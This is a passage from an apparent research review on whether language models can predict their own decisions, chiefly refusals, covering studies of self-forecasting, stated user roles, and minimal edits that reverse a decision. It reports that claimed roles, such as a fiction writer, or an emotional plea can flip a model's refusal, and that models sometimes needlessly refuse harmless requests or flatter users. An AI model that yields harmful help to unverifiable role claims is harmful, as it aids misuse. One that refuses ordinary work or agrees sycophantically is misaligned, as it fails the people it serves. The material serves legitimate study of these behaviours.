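Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) returned to this kind of question in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, and did find an advantage. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who sorted the reasons given in refusals.) They trained models on three tasks, one of which was to say whether removing a hint would change the answer to a multiple-choice question.

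They took questions from MMLU and added a hint pointing to one of the four options at random. For Qwen3-8B, the hint gave that option (for example, B) as the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, it gave the option as the answer to "the previous, unrelated question". They chose these wordings so that each model would follow the hint on some questions and ignore it on others. They ran each model with and without the hint and recorded whether its answer changed.

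They then trained both models on about 12,600 of these results and tested them on about 1,400 new questions. The forecaster saw the question and the hint, and predicted whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the answer would be without it. The model being forecast stayed fixed, unlike Binder's M1. In self-prediction, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B forecast the original Qwen3-8B.

| Model being forecast | Forecaster | Both parts correct | F1 on whether the answer changes | Answer without the hint correct |
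|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 63.8% | 74.2 | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.7% | 71.3 | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 8.1% | 33.4 | 15.5% |

The F1 score here averages the scores for changed and unchanged answers, so a forecaster that always gave the same verdict would score below 50.

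Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. Qwen's advantage was 25 points and Llama's was 7 on getting both parts right. Llama's advantage was only 3 points on predicting whether the answer would change at all, which is the closest equivalent to predicting whether a refusal would flip. The two models received different hints, so we can't tell from the table whether Qwen is better at predicting itself or had an easier hint.

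Part of the advantage also has a simple explanation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question, while Llama has to learn where Qwen's knowledge differs from its own. This explanation is consistent with self-simulation and requires no special awareness of how the hint works.

Training was essential in this experiment. The untrained Qwen predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, but the answer changed in about two-thirds of the test questions. It was nearly always right about its answer when the hint made no difference, but right only 10.3% of the time when the hint changed the answer.

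Results from planted hints may also overstate what training achieves elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues point to a training method that gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. A model also seems to have an advantage in explaining itself, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped to predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did.

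### Is it the same model, or just a similar one?

If similar models forecast each other well, a model may have an advantage in forecasting itself simply because no model is more similar to it than its own copy.

Li and colleagues tested this on another task, in which they trained several models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that responds to a certain kind of input, such as the names of cities. The researchers also measured how closely each model's internal activity resembled Llama 3.1 8B's. The first score in the table comes from a judge model that compared each description with a reference. The second measures how well descriptions of Llama's raw internal activity predict which words that activity responds to.

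| Model describing Llama 3.1 8B | Similarity to Llama 3.1 8B | Score on features | Score on raw activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | identical | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 94% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained further to follow instructions | 89% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger relative | 54% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

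On this task, Llama 3.1 8B's predecessor described it as well as it described itself, so being similar was enough to match a model's description of itself. The scores for raw activity fell as the models became less similar. Li and colleagues did not repeat these measurements on the hint task, where they compared only Qwen and Llama, which have little in common internally.

Other researchers have made the same objection to Binder's result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports their finding that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that being the same model adds nothing beyond this. The paper accepts that models predict themselves best and attributes this to a model's access to the concepts it has learned. It does not treat the results as evidence that a model is aware of its own processing.

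One experiment on hints suggests that similarity is not the whole explanation. Guo and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to forecast the effect of removing a hint. They then trained a second copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the first copy's behaviour and on correct forecasts of it. The two copies should have been extremely similar, but the second forecast the first correctly 78.5% of the time, while the first forecast itself correctly about 88% of the time. They ran this control only on the hint task.

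### The same contest for refusals

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model predicts its own refusals better than another model can. Binder and colleagues removed refused prompts from their data because the second character of a refusal isn't worth predicting. They thank a colleague for code and data on refusing dangerous requests, but report no experiment that used them. In Gondil's study, each model predicted only its own refusals. Guo and colleagues trained a model to predict refusals, but compared it with its own earlier version, not with a different model.

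*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, gives little reason to expect that models without special training predict themselves better than other models can. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how they would behave in nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving way to pushback or misusing a tool. The models' forecasts correlated at only 0.04 with their real behaviour, or 0.24 if the models saw the exact test items. When the same detailed question was about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did, and the most advanced models were not clearly better in this respect.

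A first test on refusals would need no new model runs, because the four models in Gondil's study forecast and answered the same 900 wordings. The data could show whether Sonnet 4's forecasts match its own refusals better than they match GPT-5.2's, and whether GPT-5.2's forecasts predict Sonnet 4's refusals as well as Sonnet 4's own forecasts do. If GPT-5.2 predicts them equally well, a shared sense of what is harmful would explain most of the accuracy. The comparison would have to account for each model's cutoff for forecasting a refusal, since a model that forecasts refusal too readily could predict itself less accurately than another model does, even if it ranked the requests better.

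A full version would follow Binder's design:

1. Choose two models of similar ability that refuse different things. If they refuse the same requests, each can forecast the other by forecasting itself.
2. Run the first model many times on each request and its variants, and record the refusal rates.
3. Train both models on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, with the question "Would your response be a refusal?" and a definition of what counts as one.
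4. Measure the first model's refusals again, because the training may have changed them.
5. Have both models forecast which variants would flip the response, on topics that neither has trained on.
6. Repeat with the roles reversed, and add a close relative of the first model as a third forecaster to separate privileged access from similarity.

The main obstacle is the number of flips required. Suppose the first model predicts 80% of its own flips and the second predicts 75% of them. If the two sets of forecasts are independent, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.16 + 0.1875)/n], where n is the number of flips. The 5-point gap equals two standard errors when n is about 560. If one variant in 20 flips the response, researchers would need to test about 11,000 variants, each with repeated runs. Detecting an advantage as large as Qwen's on the hint task would take far fewer flips, but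 detecting one as small as Llama's 3 points would take about 1,500.

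## Predicting how the user's stated role changes a refusal

In June 2026, Guo and colleagues published the most direct test so far of whether a model can predict how a change to a request would change its refusal. They gave the model a request and a system prompt that assigned the user a role, such as an assistant in a children's after-school homework program or a certified sex-education teacher preparing materials for adults. The model had to predict how its response would change if the system prompt were removed.

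Roles are worth testing because users can claim any role and a chatbot can't check. A model may help a supposed fiction writer with a harmful request, or refuse a harmless one from a kindergarten teacher. The researchers tested refusals on one model, Qwen3-8B.

### How they made the training data

The requests came from two public collections. FalseReject contains harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, and WildJailbreak supplied harmful ones. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, wrote the roles, some meant to push Qwen towards refusing and others towards complying. Qwen responded to each request with the role and again without it, and a judge model labelled each response as refusal or compliance. The two labels determined the correct forecast:

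| Response with the role | Response without the role | Correct forecast if the role is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | No change, still refuses |
| Complies | Complies | No change, still complies |
| Refuses | Complies | Changes to compliance |
| Complies | Refuses | Changes to refusal |

The researchers trained Qwen on 14,624 harmless and 8,812 harmful requests and kept back 1,187 of each kind for testing. Each label seems to rest on a single response, so many labels may be wrong. If Qwen's responses vary as much from run to run as Llama 3.1 8B's did in Larsen's experiment, about one pair of labels in seven would incorrectly indicate whether the role caused a change.

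### Keeping the behaviour close to the original

Training a model to forecast its behaviour also changes that behaviour, and the labels then describe a model that no longer exists. The researchers limited this drift by adding a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L(M) = E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))]

M is the model in training, M₀ is the original Qwen, and E is the average over the training examples. The term before the plus sign trains M to forecast. In it, q is a question about removing the role, and e is the correct forecast, based on what M₀ did. The term shrinks as M gives the correct forecast a higher probability.

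The term after the plus sign is the penalty. In it, x is an ordinary input, y is a response to it, and the KL divergence measures how far M's probabilities for the possible responses have moved from M₀'s. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The number λ is the penalty's weight, which the researchers set to 1 in their main experiments.

Suppose there were only two possible responses, and the original Qwen refused a request 90% of the time. If the trained model refused it 80% of the time, the penalty would be 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If it refused half the time, the penalty would be much larger, about 0.37.

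The penalty reduces the drift but does not stop it. In the hint task, Qwen predicts whether removing a hint would change its answer to a multiple-choice question. During training on this task, Qwen gave the same pair of answers as the original model on about 86% of questions with the penalty and about 54% without it.

### Forecasting the old behaviour or the new

Suppose the original Qwen refuses to explain how to pick a lock, whether or not the user is a locksmith, and the trained Qwen explains it in both cases. A model that had only learned the original's behaviour would predict "no change, still refuses", while one that follows its own current behaviour would predict "no change, still complies".

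The researchers ran the trained model on the test requests, with and without the role, and scored its forecasts against both its own behaviour and the original model's. The forecasts fit its own behaviour better, even though it was trained on descriptions of the original model. The researchers call this introspective coupling. GPT-4o's forecasts also followed its changed behaviour in an experiment by Binder and colleagues.

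Guo and colleagues found coupling on refusals and on two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. One was the hint task. In the other, Qwen judged whether the author of a Reddit post about a personal conflict was in the wrong, and the cue was a system prompt that framed the story. The result depends entirely on the cases where the trained Qwen and the original behaved differently:

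| Task | Training examples | Forecasts that sided with the current behaviour where it differed from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Hint in a multiple-choice question | about 12,600 | 79% |
| Judging a Reddit post | about 22,500 | 82% |
| Refusal with a stated role | 23,436 | 63% |

Qwen's 63% on refusals is unlikely to be chance. Predictions that favoured neither its old nor its new behaviour would score 50%, and even if the two versions of Qwen differed on only a tenth of the 2,374 test requests, 63% would be about four standard errors above that. The effect is still modest, since Qwen's predictions did not match its current behaviour in more than a third of the cases where the two versions differed.

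The 63% also mixes two abilities: knowing which requests the model now refuses, and knowing what a role does. The lock-picking example would count towards coupling even though the role makes no difference there, so a model could get part of its score from the first ability alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's forecasts of whether the response would change at all also fitted its current behaviour better than the original's.

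Noisy labels may explain part of the difference between refusals and the other tasks. Sometimes the two versions of Qwen appear to differ only because of randomness in a single response. The forecast is then equally likely to match either label, which pulls the score towards 50%. If 55% of the differences on refusals were of this kind, and the forecasts matched the current behaviour in 79% of the rest, the score would be 63%. Running each input many times would show whether this happened.

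A refusal is harder to predict than a single letter or a short verdict because it depends on the whole response. The researchers note that Qwen3-8B tends to refuse indirectly, with a long justification, so its opening words may reveal little about whether it is refusing.

The researchers ruled out another possibility, that training made Qwen's refusals more regular and so easier for any model to forecast, but only on the hint task. The second copy of Qwen, which they had trained to forecast the first, was no more accurate than the first copy was at forecasting the original, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn than the old.

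Without the penalty on drift, the result reversed on all three tasks, and the forecasts fitted the original Qwen better than the trained one.

Before training, Qwen gave a completely correct forecast only 14% to 18% of the time across the three tasks, even with worked examples in the prompt. Picking one of the four possible forecasts at random would be right 25% of the time. Scoring below that suggests that Qwen misunderstood the question, so these results are weak evidence of what it knew about its own refusals. In a related test with invented questions, the untrained Qwen confused the format and, when asked for its answer without the hint, gave the answer it would give with it. Gondil's larger models, also without special training, forecast 80% to 96% of their responses correctly, but they only had to say whether they would refuse a request as written.

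### The missing refusals

A change to refusal, one of the four outcomes, hardly ever occurred in the training data, and the trained model never learned to predict it. Its forecast is therefore wrong whenever removing the role would make Qwen refuse a request it had answered. The model can be right about requests that Qwen refuses or answers regardless of the role, and it can predict a change to compliance.

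It is unclear which role effects are missing. Guo and colleagues write that the system prompt rarely flips a response to refusal, which suggests that roles almost never made Qwen refuse a request it would otherwise answer. But their forecasts describe what happens when the role is removed, so "changes to refusal" could instead mean that Qwen complied because of the role and would refuse without it.

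How often roles caused refusals, and how often they led the model to comply, matters to anyone using the forecasts. If roles rarely caused refusals, the model has had little practice predicting when it will needlessly refuse a kindergarten teacher. If they rarely led it to comply, it has had little practice predicting when it will give harmful help to someone claiming to be a fiction writer. The researchers gave both needless refusals and harmful help as reasons for studying roles.

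Other models do start refusing because of a role. In an experiment by Kucherenko and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B did so on English texts when users claimed to be legal counsel. A data set built around that role and that model would contain many of the examples that Qwen's data set lacked.

Researchers can also search deliberately for edits that flip a response. Zeng and colleagues had a helper model propose edits to a prompt, some meant to change the response and others meant to leave it alone. They tested each edit on the model under study and sent failures back for revision until the edit worked or they gave up. They used the results to build yes-or-no questions about whether an edit changes the response. For Llama 3.1 8B, the answers split 42.5% to 57.5%. They built this training data from about 100 public data sets.

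The same method could produce requests that a model starts refusing after a small edit. But a model trained on balanced data may predict flips too often, because most changes to ordinary requests don't affect whether the model refuses. Researchers would also need to test it on the natural mix of requests, and perhaps raise its cutoff for predicting a flip.

### Extra training that shifts refusals

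Developers usually train a model on many kinds of data at once, and some of it can change what the model refuses. Guo and colleagues tested whether Qwen's forecasts would stay accurate as its refusals changed. They mixed the refusal training data with either FineWeb, a large collection of ordinary web text, or a set of harmful requests paired with blunt refusals. Neither dataset contained any forecasts.

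Both collections shifted Qwen's behaviour, and in both cases its forecasts fitted its new behaviour better than its original behaviour. A sibling model trained on the refusal forecasts without the extra data predicted the shifted model's behaviour less accurately than the shifted model did.

This comparison doesn't show privileged access, because the sibling had seen no examples of the shifted behaviour. An outside model trained on such examples might have done as well as the shifted model. The judge may also recognise the blunt refusals more easily than Qwen's usual long-winded ones, in which case part of the measured shift would come from wording, with no change in which requests Qwen declines.

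A cleaner demonstration used invented multiple-choice questions, such as which label a fictional classification scheme gives to a "sorvian crystal". The researchers trained Qwen on the answers to these questions and on forecasts about ordinary questions with hints. When they added hints to the invented questions, Qwen correctly forecast the effect of removing them 90.5% of the time, while a sibling model that had not been trained on those questions did no better than chance. Self-simulation could explain this, because only Qwen had learned answers it could recall.

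The training lowered Qwen's scores on some tests of general ability. The version trained on refusal forecasts and web text fell from 87.3% to 82.6% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 54.5% to 47.8% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Most of its other scores hardly changed. The researchers did not separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the web text.

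### Shared activity inside the model

The evidence that forecasting and behavior share internal activity comes only from the hint task. When the researchers copied activity between questions, the effects on Qwen's answers and forecasts correlated at 0.89. In a model trained without the penalty, which showed no coupling, the correlation was 0.53.

Part of this link could come from a model's estimate of its own uncertainty, which is simpler than a shared decision process. A hint probably matters most when a model is unsure of the answer, so a model that had learned to estimate its uncertainty would use some of the same activity for its forecast, without working through the decision itself. Whether refusals and forecasts of refusals share activity in this way remains untested.

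### What makes the coupling appear

Guo and colleagues propose that coupling requires the training labels to stay close to the model's current behaviour throughout training. Two experiments on the hint task support this. In the first, they varied the weight of the penalty. Coupling appeared once the weight reached about 0.005, which was also where the model began to stay much closer to the original. In the second, they made new labels from the model's current behaviour at every step and replaced some with wrong answers. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right, and at 60% or below the forecasts became poor altogether.

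Other results on the same task don't fit. The researchers tried LoRA, a method that uses less compute and trains only a small set of added weights. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. The model drifted less with LoRA than with full training, so the labels stayed closer to its behaviour and coupling should have appeared. But coupling was absent up to rank 80, appeared at rank 96 and grew with rank up to 256, the highest they tried.

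The results at different learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model, also contradict the proposal. At the lowest rate, the researchers found no coupling. At higher rates, the model drifted further from the behaviour that the labels described, and the gap in favour of its current behaviour grew.

Some of that growth comes from how the gap is calculated. The gap equals the share of cases where the old and new behaviour differ, multiplied by how much more often the forecasts match the new behaviour than the old in those cases. If the forecasts match the new behaviour in 79% of the differing cases and the old in 21%, the gap is about 9 points when 16% of cases differ and 23 points when 40% do. A wider gap therefore doesn't mean that the model forecasts itself better, and Qwen's forecasts of its own behaviour became less accurate as the rate rose. But the calculation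 doesn't explain why the forecasts still matched the model's current behaviour more often than its old behaviour after it had drifted so far.

A test with another model's labels is also hard to reconcile with the 70% threshold. The researchers trained Qwen on labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's own labels on only 53% of questions, while the penalty kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original Qwen's. Coupling persisted, although Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. The researchers conclude that labels made for one model may be reusable for a similar one. The threshold may not be general, because they found it at five times their usual learning rate, after seeing that wrong labels did little harm at the usual rate.

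They acknowledge that the LoRA and learning-rate results count against their explanation. They write in their abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, that coupling occurs "only when" the labels stay similar enough to the model's behaviour. The full paper's abstract omits "only", which fits the evidence better. They also found coupling on the hint task in four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. But they ran none of these experiments on refusals, so nobody knows which settings matter for refusals.

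### Forecasts by an unrelated model

The only other model that forecast Qwen's refusals in this study was the sibling, which also began as Qwen3-8B. The second copy in the hint experiment began as Qwen3-8B too, so we can't tell from either comparison how well a model from another family would forecast Qwen's refusals. Li and colleagues did compare Qwen with Llama, but none of their three tasks involved refusals.

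In the closest test, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to estimate how likely an added or replaced instruction was to change a model's response. Each model then predicted changes in both its own responses and the other's. About a quarter of the test prompts concerned safety, and for these, a changed response meant a switch between refusing and complying. One edit replaced a warning that the model must refuse with a plea from someone whose family had been kidnapped.

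In the tests, models did not consistently predict changes in their own responses better than another model could. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted changes in Llama's responses better than Llama did, but self-prediction did have an advantage when Qwen was paired with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The comparison pooled safety prompts with mathematics, coding and social bias prompts, so it can't show whether refusals follow the same pattern.

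The word "introspective" can also suggest more than the experiment supports. Guo and colleagues use it for forecasts that match behaviour, and they don't claim that Qwen is aware of its own processing. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, training can give a model a mechanism for one task without revealing any general capacity. Qwen's poor scores before training are consistent with that account, but also with Qwen needing to learn the question format.

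A test on a different kind of change would help separate these explanations, but each of Guo's models was trained and tested on a single type of cue. Karvonen and colleagues call such settings narrow because they involve one known input feature and one behaviour chosen in advance. They knew of no earlier training of this kind that carried over to an entirely new setting. Qwen's training on roles may therefore not help it predict the effect of a new purpose or a different wording.

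## Naming the smallest change that would reverse a decision

In the experiment on roles, Guo and colleagues chose the change, and Qwen only had to predict its effect. Users who have been refused often want to know what change would have reversed the refusal, and that is harder to answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, published by Mayne and colleagues in September 2025, is the most careful test of whether models can name such a change. It used decisions other than refusals, such as whether a house is worth more than a certain price.

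One of their examples is a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. Suppose the model would predict a low risk at 110 or below. If a doctor asks what would have to be different for a low-risk prediction, "120" is wrong because the model would still predict a high risk. "80" is correct, but the doctor learns little from it about where the prediction changes. "110" is correct and informative, because it is the highest pressure at which the model would predict a low risk.

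An edit is valid if it reverses the model's decision when the model sees the edited input in a fresh context. It is minimal if no smaller edit would do the same. Checking validity takes one or a few runs of the edited input. Checking minimality requires knowing the nearest input that reverses the decision, which usually means searching a vast number of possible inputs.

### Mapping every decision

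Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks with so few possible inputs that they could run all of them:

| Task | What the input describes | Question | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Age and education | Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? | 1,920 |
| House price | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors | Is this house worth more than $1.5 million? | 1,600 |
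| Heart disease | Age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol | Does this patient have heart disease? | 1,936 |

The researchers tested seven models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and four open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the question for every input, which gave the researchers a complete record of its decisions. They compared each model only with itself, so its answers didn't have to be true.

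They then asked the model to revise each input so that its answer would change. In a separate conversation, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how they would measure size. They looked up each revised input on the model's map to see whether the decision had changed.

Their measure of size, Gower's distance, is the average change across the features, with each change expressed as a share of that feature's full range:

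d(x, x′) = (1/p) Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here x is the original input, x′ is the edited one, and p is the number of features. The distance is 0 for identical inputs and 1 for inputs at opposite extremes of every feature. The excess distance of a valid edit measures how far the model overshot, and equals the edit's distance from the original minus that of the nearest edit that would have worked.

In the researchers' example, a model predicts that a 65-year-old who left school after sixth grade has an income below $50,000. Asked for any revision that would reverse this prediction, the model proposes a 35-year-old with a bachelor's degree. Ages range from 17 to 96, so the age change is 30/79, or 0.38. The bachelor's degree is 12 steps higher on a scale of 24 education levels, so the education change is 12/23, or 0.52. The two changes average 0.45.

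Suppose the nearest input that the model places above $50,000 is a 65-year-old with an associate's degree, one step below a bachelor's. Its distance is half of 11/23, or 0.24. The proposed edit is then valid but overshoots by 0.21, about a fifth of the full range of inputs, and a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the person's age mattered.

When asked for the smallest revision that would change its answer, the model proposes a 55-year-old with the same sixth-grade education. The edit's distance is only 0.06, but in this hypothetical case the model would still answer "below $50,000", so the edit is invalid.

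### Too far or not far enough

These are the averages for the seven models:

| Task | Revision requested | Edits that reversed the decision | Overshoot of those edits | Edits that were exactly minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any | 97% | 13% | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest | 36% | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| House price | Any | 96% | 36% | under 0.1% |
| House price | Smallest | 20% | 2.6% | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any | 98% | 36% | under 0.1% |
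| Heart disease | Smallest | 27% | 2.1% | 14.4% |

When the models could make any revision, they nearly always reversed their decisions but overshot by a wide margin. All of o3's edits worked, but they overshot by an average of 16% on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house possible in 46% of cases (10,000 square feet, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors), a change almost anyone could predict would work.

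When the models had to find the smallest revision, most of their edits changed too little to reverse the decision. No model found the exact minimum for more than 32% of the inputs in any task. Neither more capable models nor those that reason at length before answering were clearly better. On the income task, Claude Sonnet 3.7's edits reversed the decision most often, at 67%, while those of the two DeepSeek reasoning models did so only about 10% of the time.

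At least half of the small edits that worked were exactly minimal. A model that always made a tiny change would get a similar result without knowing where its decisions changed, because its edits would succeed only for inputs already next to the boundary, where a tiny change is also the smallest one that works. The researchers make a similar point to explain why the successful edits were so small. Scoring a simple rule, such as always moving one step in the likeliest direction, would show how much of the models' success came from simply making tiny changes.

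### Possible excuses for the models

The models might have failed because their decisions were unstable, leaving no fixed boundary to find. In a test of this explanation, o3 wrote 50 versions of the income question and Llama 3.3 70B answered them at temperature 1. Its answers varied only in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under all 50 versions.

The choice of distance measure didn't explain the failures either. With each of three alternatives tested on Llama, including one based on similarity of meaning, all the unrestricted edits worked, but only 12% to 13% of the smallest edits did. The pattern also held across twenty rewordings of each instruction.

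Some models may have struggled with the arithmetic. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, the models that don't reason at length were right 58% to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The reasoning models were right 98% to 100% of the time, but their edits still failed.

The researchers then read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while revising house data. It worked out what usually makes a house cheaper, but never asked how it would itself judge the revised house. In a further experiment, they told it to do so, in six steps:

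1. Propose a revision.
2. Imagine seeing the revised data in a new conversation and predict the answer.
3. Check whether that answer differs from the original one.
4. If it does, try a smaller change, and if not, try a larger one.
5. Repeat this for at least five revisions.
6. Choose the closest revision that should work.

The model followed the steps, but its success rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and its overshoot grew slightly. In one published sample, it considered cutting a 10,000-square-foot house by 500 square feet and wrongly predicted that this would bring the price below $1.5 million, reasoning that area matters a lot to price. The search depends on such predictions, and the researchers saw many wrong ones but did not count them.

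*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* suggests that models predict their own behavior poorly because ordinary training never rewards them for doing it well. Mayne is less certain in a blog summary of the paper, because training on long tasks may reward a model for knowing what it can do. The models Binder and colleagues tested predicted their own behavior poorly until they were trained to do it, so similar training might help a model search for its own decision boundary. The seven models in Mayne's paper are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

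### When the rules are in front of the model

A model can also fail to name a sufficient change when a request is refused for more than one reason. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this with decisions that followed written rules, such as those for US public housing. In one case, a family had too much in assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

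The five most advanced models in the study did much better. With the rules in the prompt, their explanations mentioned enough to reverse 92% to 99% of the denials that had several reasons, although the average fell to 84% when there were four or more reasons. Without the rules, the rate for Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, fell from 97% to 58%.

The success of these models suggests that strong models can work out which changes matter when they can read the rules behind a decision. It isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because the rules were someone else's, and a model asked about its own refusal has no such rules to read.

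The success rates also come from a lenient test. Arunkumar counted an explanation as sufficient if any change to the facts it mentioned would reverse the denial, even a change the explanation never proposed. When three small models had to say exactly what the applicant should change, following their advice worked only 17% to 21% of the time.

### Larger models and edits to text

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a more encouraging result for edits to ordinary text. It tested ten open models with about 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether a film review was positive or negative, or whether one statement followed from another. The model then changed the text as little as possible to try to reverse its own answer, and judged the edited text.

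Larger models succeeded much more often. On film reviews, the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 17% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. Across all the tests, model size and success had a correlation of 0.87, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

The conflict with Mayne's result arises partly because most of the improvement with size happened among models smaller than any Mayne and colleagues tested. Meta's Llama models, for example, reversed their judgement of film reviews 3% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 80% at 8 billion and 82% at 70 billion.

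The task was also easier because a model could do it without knowing anything particular about itself. It can make a negative review positive by replacing "dull" with "engaging", which would change almost any reader's judgement. To find the age at which it would start to predict a higher income, a model needs to know how it makes that prediction.

The smallest edit that would work is also unknown in the text tasks. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, but that doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have worked. The largest Qwen model edited about 22% of the text of a film review, so it may have changed more than it needed to, as Mayne's models did when they could make any revision. Model size correlated only weakly with closeness to the original (0.32).

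Signs of the same trade-off appeared when the models had to list the words behind their judgement and change only those. The three largest Qwen models kept more of each film review, but their success rates fell by 7 to 11 points. Other models improved, and the average success rate over all models and both tasks hardly changed.

Models failed far more often on harder text tasks. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven open models to change school mathematics problems so that the answer would be a given number. No model succeeded more than 13% of the time. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to rewrite a problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when it solved the problem in a fresh context.

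The same experiment shows why the fresh context matters. On these problems, Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, never gave the target answer in a new conversation. When its earlier answer and the instruction to edit were still in the conversation, it gave the target answer 86% of the time, probably because it was repeating the number it had just seen.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce more successful edits. Their main results don't support this, because the larger of two models from the same family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in five.

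### What this implies for refusals

None of these experiments measured refusals, so applying their results to refusals is an inference. A chatbot that has declined to write a mocking poem about a colleague could say, "I would help if the request were harmless." This is almost certainly valid, but it is as uninformative as o3's example of the largest possible house.

If the user insists on the smallest change, the chatbot may propose one that doesn't reverse the refusal, such as replacing "colleague" with "coworker". Guo and colleagues say some flips are rare in their data because safety training makes refusals very stable when the system prompt changes. Where refusals are that stable, most small edits will fail to reverse them.

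The chatbot may also refuse for more than one reason. If it refuses both because a joke mocks a real person and because the joke is about his disability, making him fictional may not be enough. An explanation that mentions only the real person would be true, but a user who acted on it would get another refusal.

Even a successful edit is hard to score, because free text has no agreed measure of distance. Adding the word "fictional" to the request changes one word, while translating it into French changes nearly all of them. A measure based on meaning would instead rate the translation as the smaller edit. In the invented example, making the colleague fictional flipped the response, and the translation had no effect. Kalyvas and colleagues used both kinds of measure because they thought no single one could capture the similarity of two texts.

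Researchers could borrow Mayne's method and build a small grid of requests. Four targets for the poem (a colleague, a manager, a fictional person or the user), four tones and three audiences would make 48 requests. Running each one 30 times would produce 1,440 responses and show which combinations the chatbot usually refuses. Researchers could measure the size of an edit by counting the features it changes, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does to find similar questions in tables of data.

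The chatbot would then name the smallest change that turns each refusal into compliance. A fair test would compare its proposals with a fixed rule, such as always making the target fictional, and with the proposals of another model that had seen the same examples of the chatbot's behaviour. The grid would cover only one kind of request, and the chatbot might refuse because of something that none of the three features describes.

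## Predicting the effect of edits to real conversations

A grid of requests tests only the features that the experimenter thought of in advance. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a way of finding other causes. They took conversations between real users and chatbots, had an AI agent search the responses for surprising behaviour, and let it edit each conversation to find out what the behaviour depended on. This gave them thousands of edits with measured effects, and they tested how well models could predict those effects. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in stories, and the researchers report no separate results for refusals.

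### How an investigation works

About 91% of the conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots. In the rest, the model had a system prompt or could use tools.

For each conversation, the researchers collected 30 responses from the model under study. The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, rated how unexpected the responses were and picked out behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of them. For each behaviour, it wrote a yes-or-no question that another model could answer from a single response. The question stayed the same throughout the investigation, so the measured rates were comparable.

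The investigator then ran about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edited the conversation, collected 30 new responses and recorded how much the rate of the behaviour changed. A judge model scored how well the experiments supported the investigator's explanation, and the researchers kept only investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

### The renamed parameters

In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's function randomNum(max, min) picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

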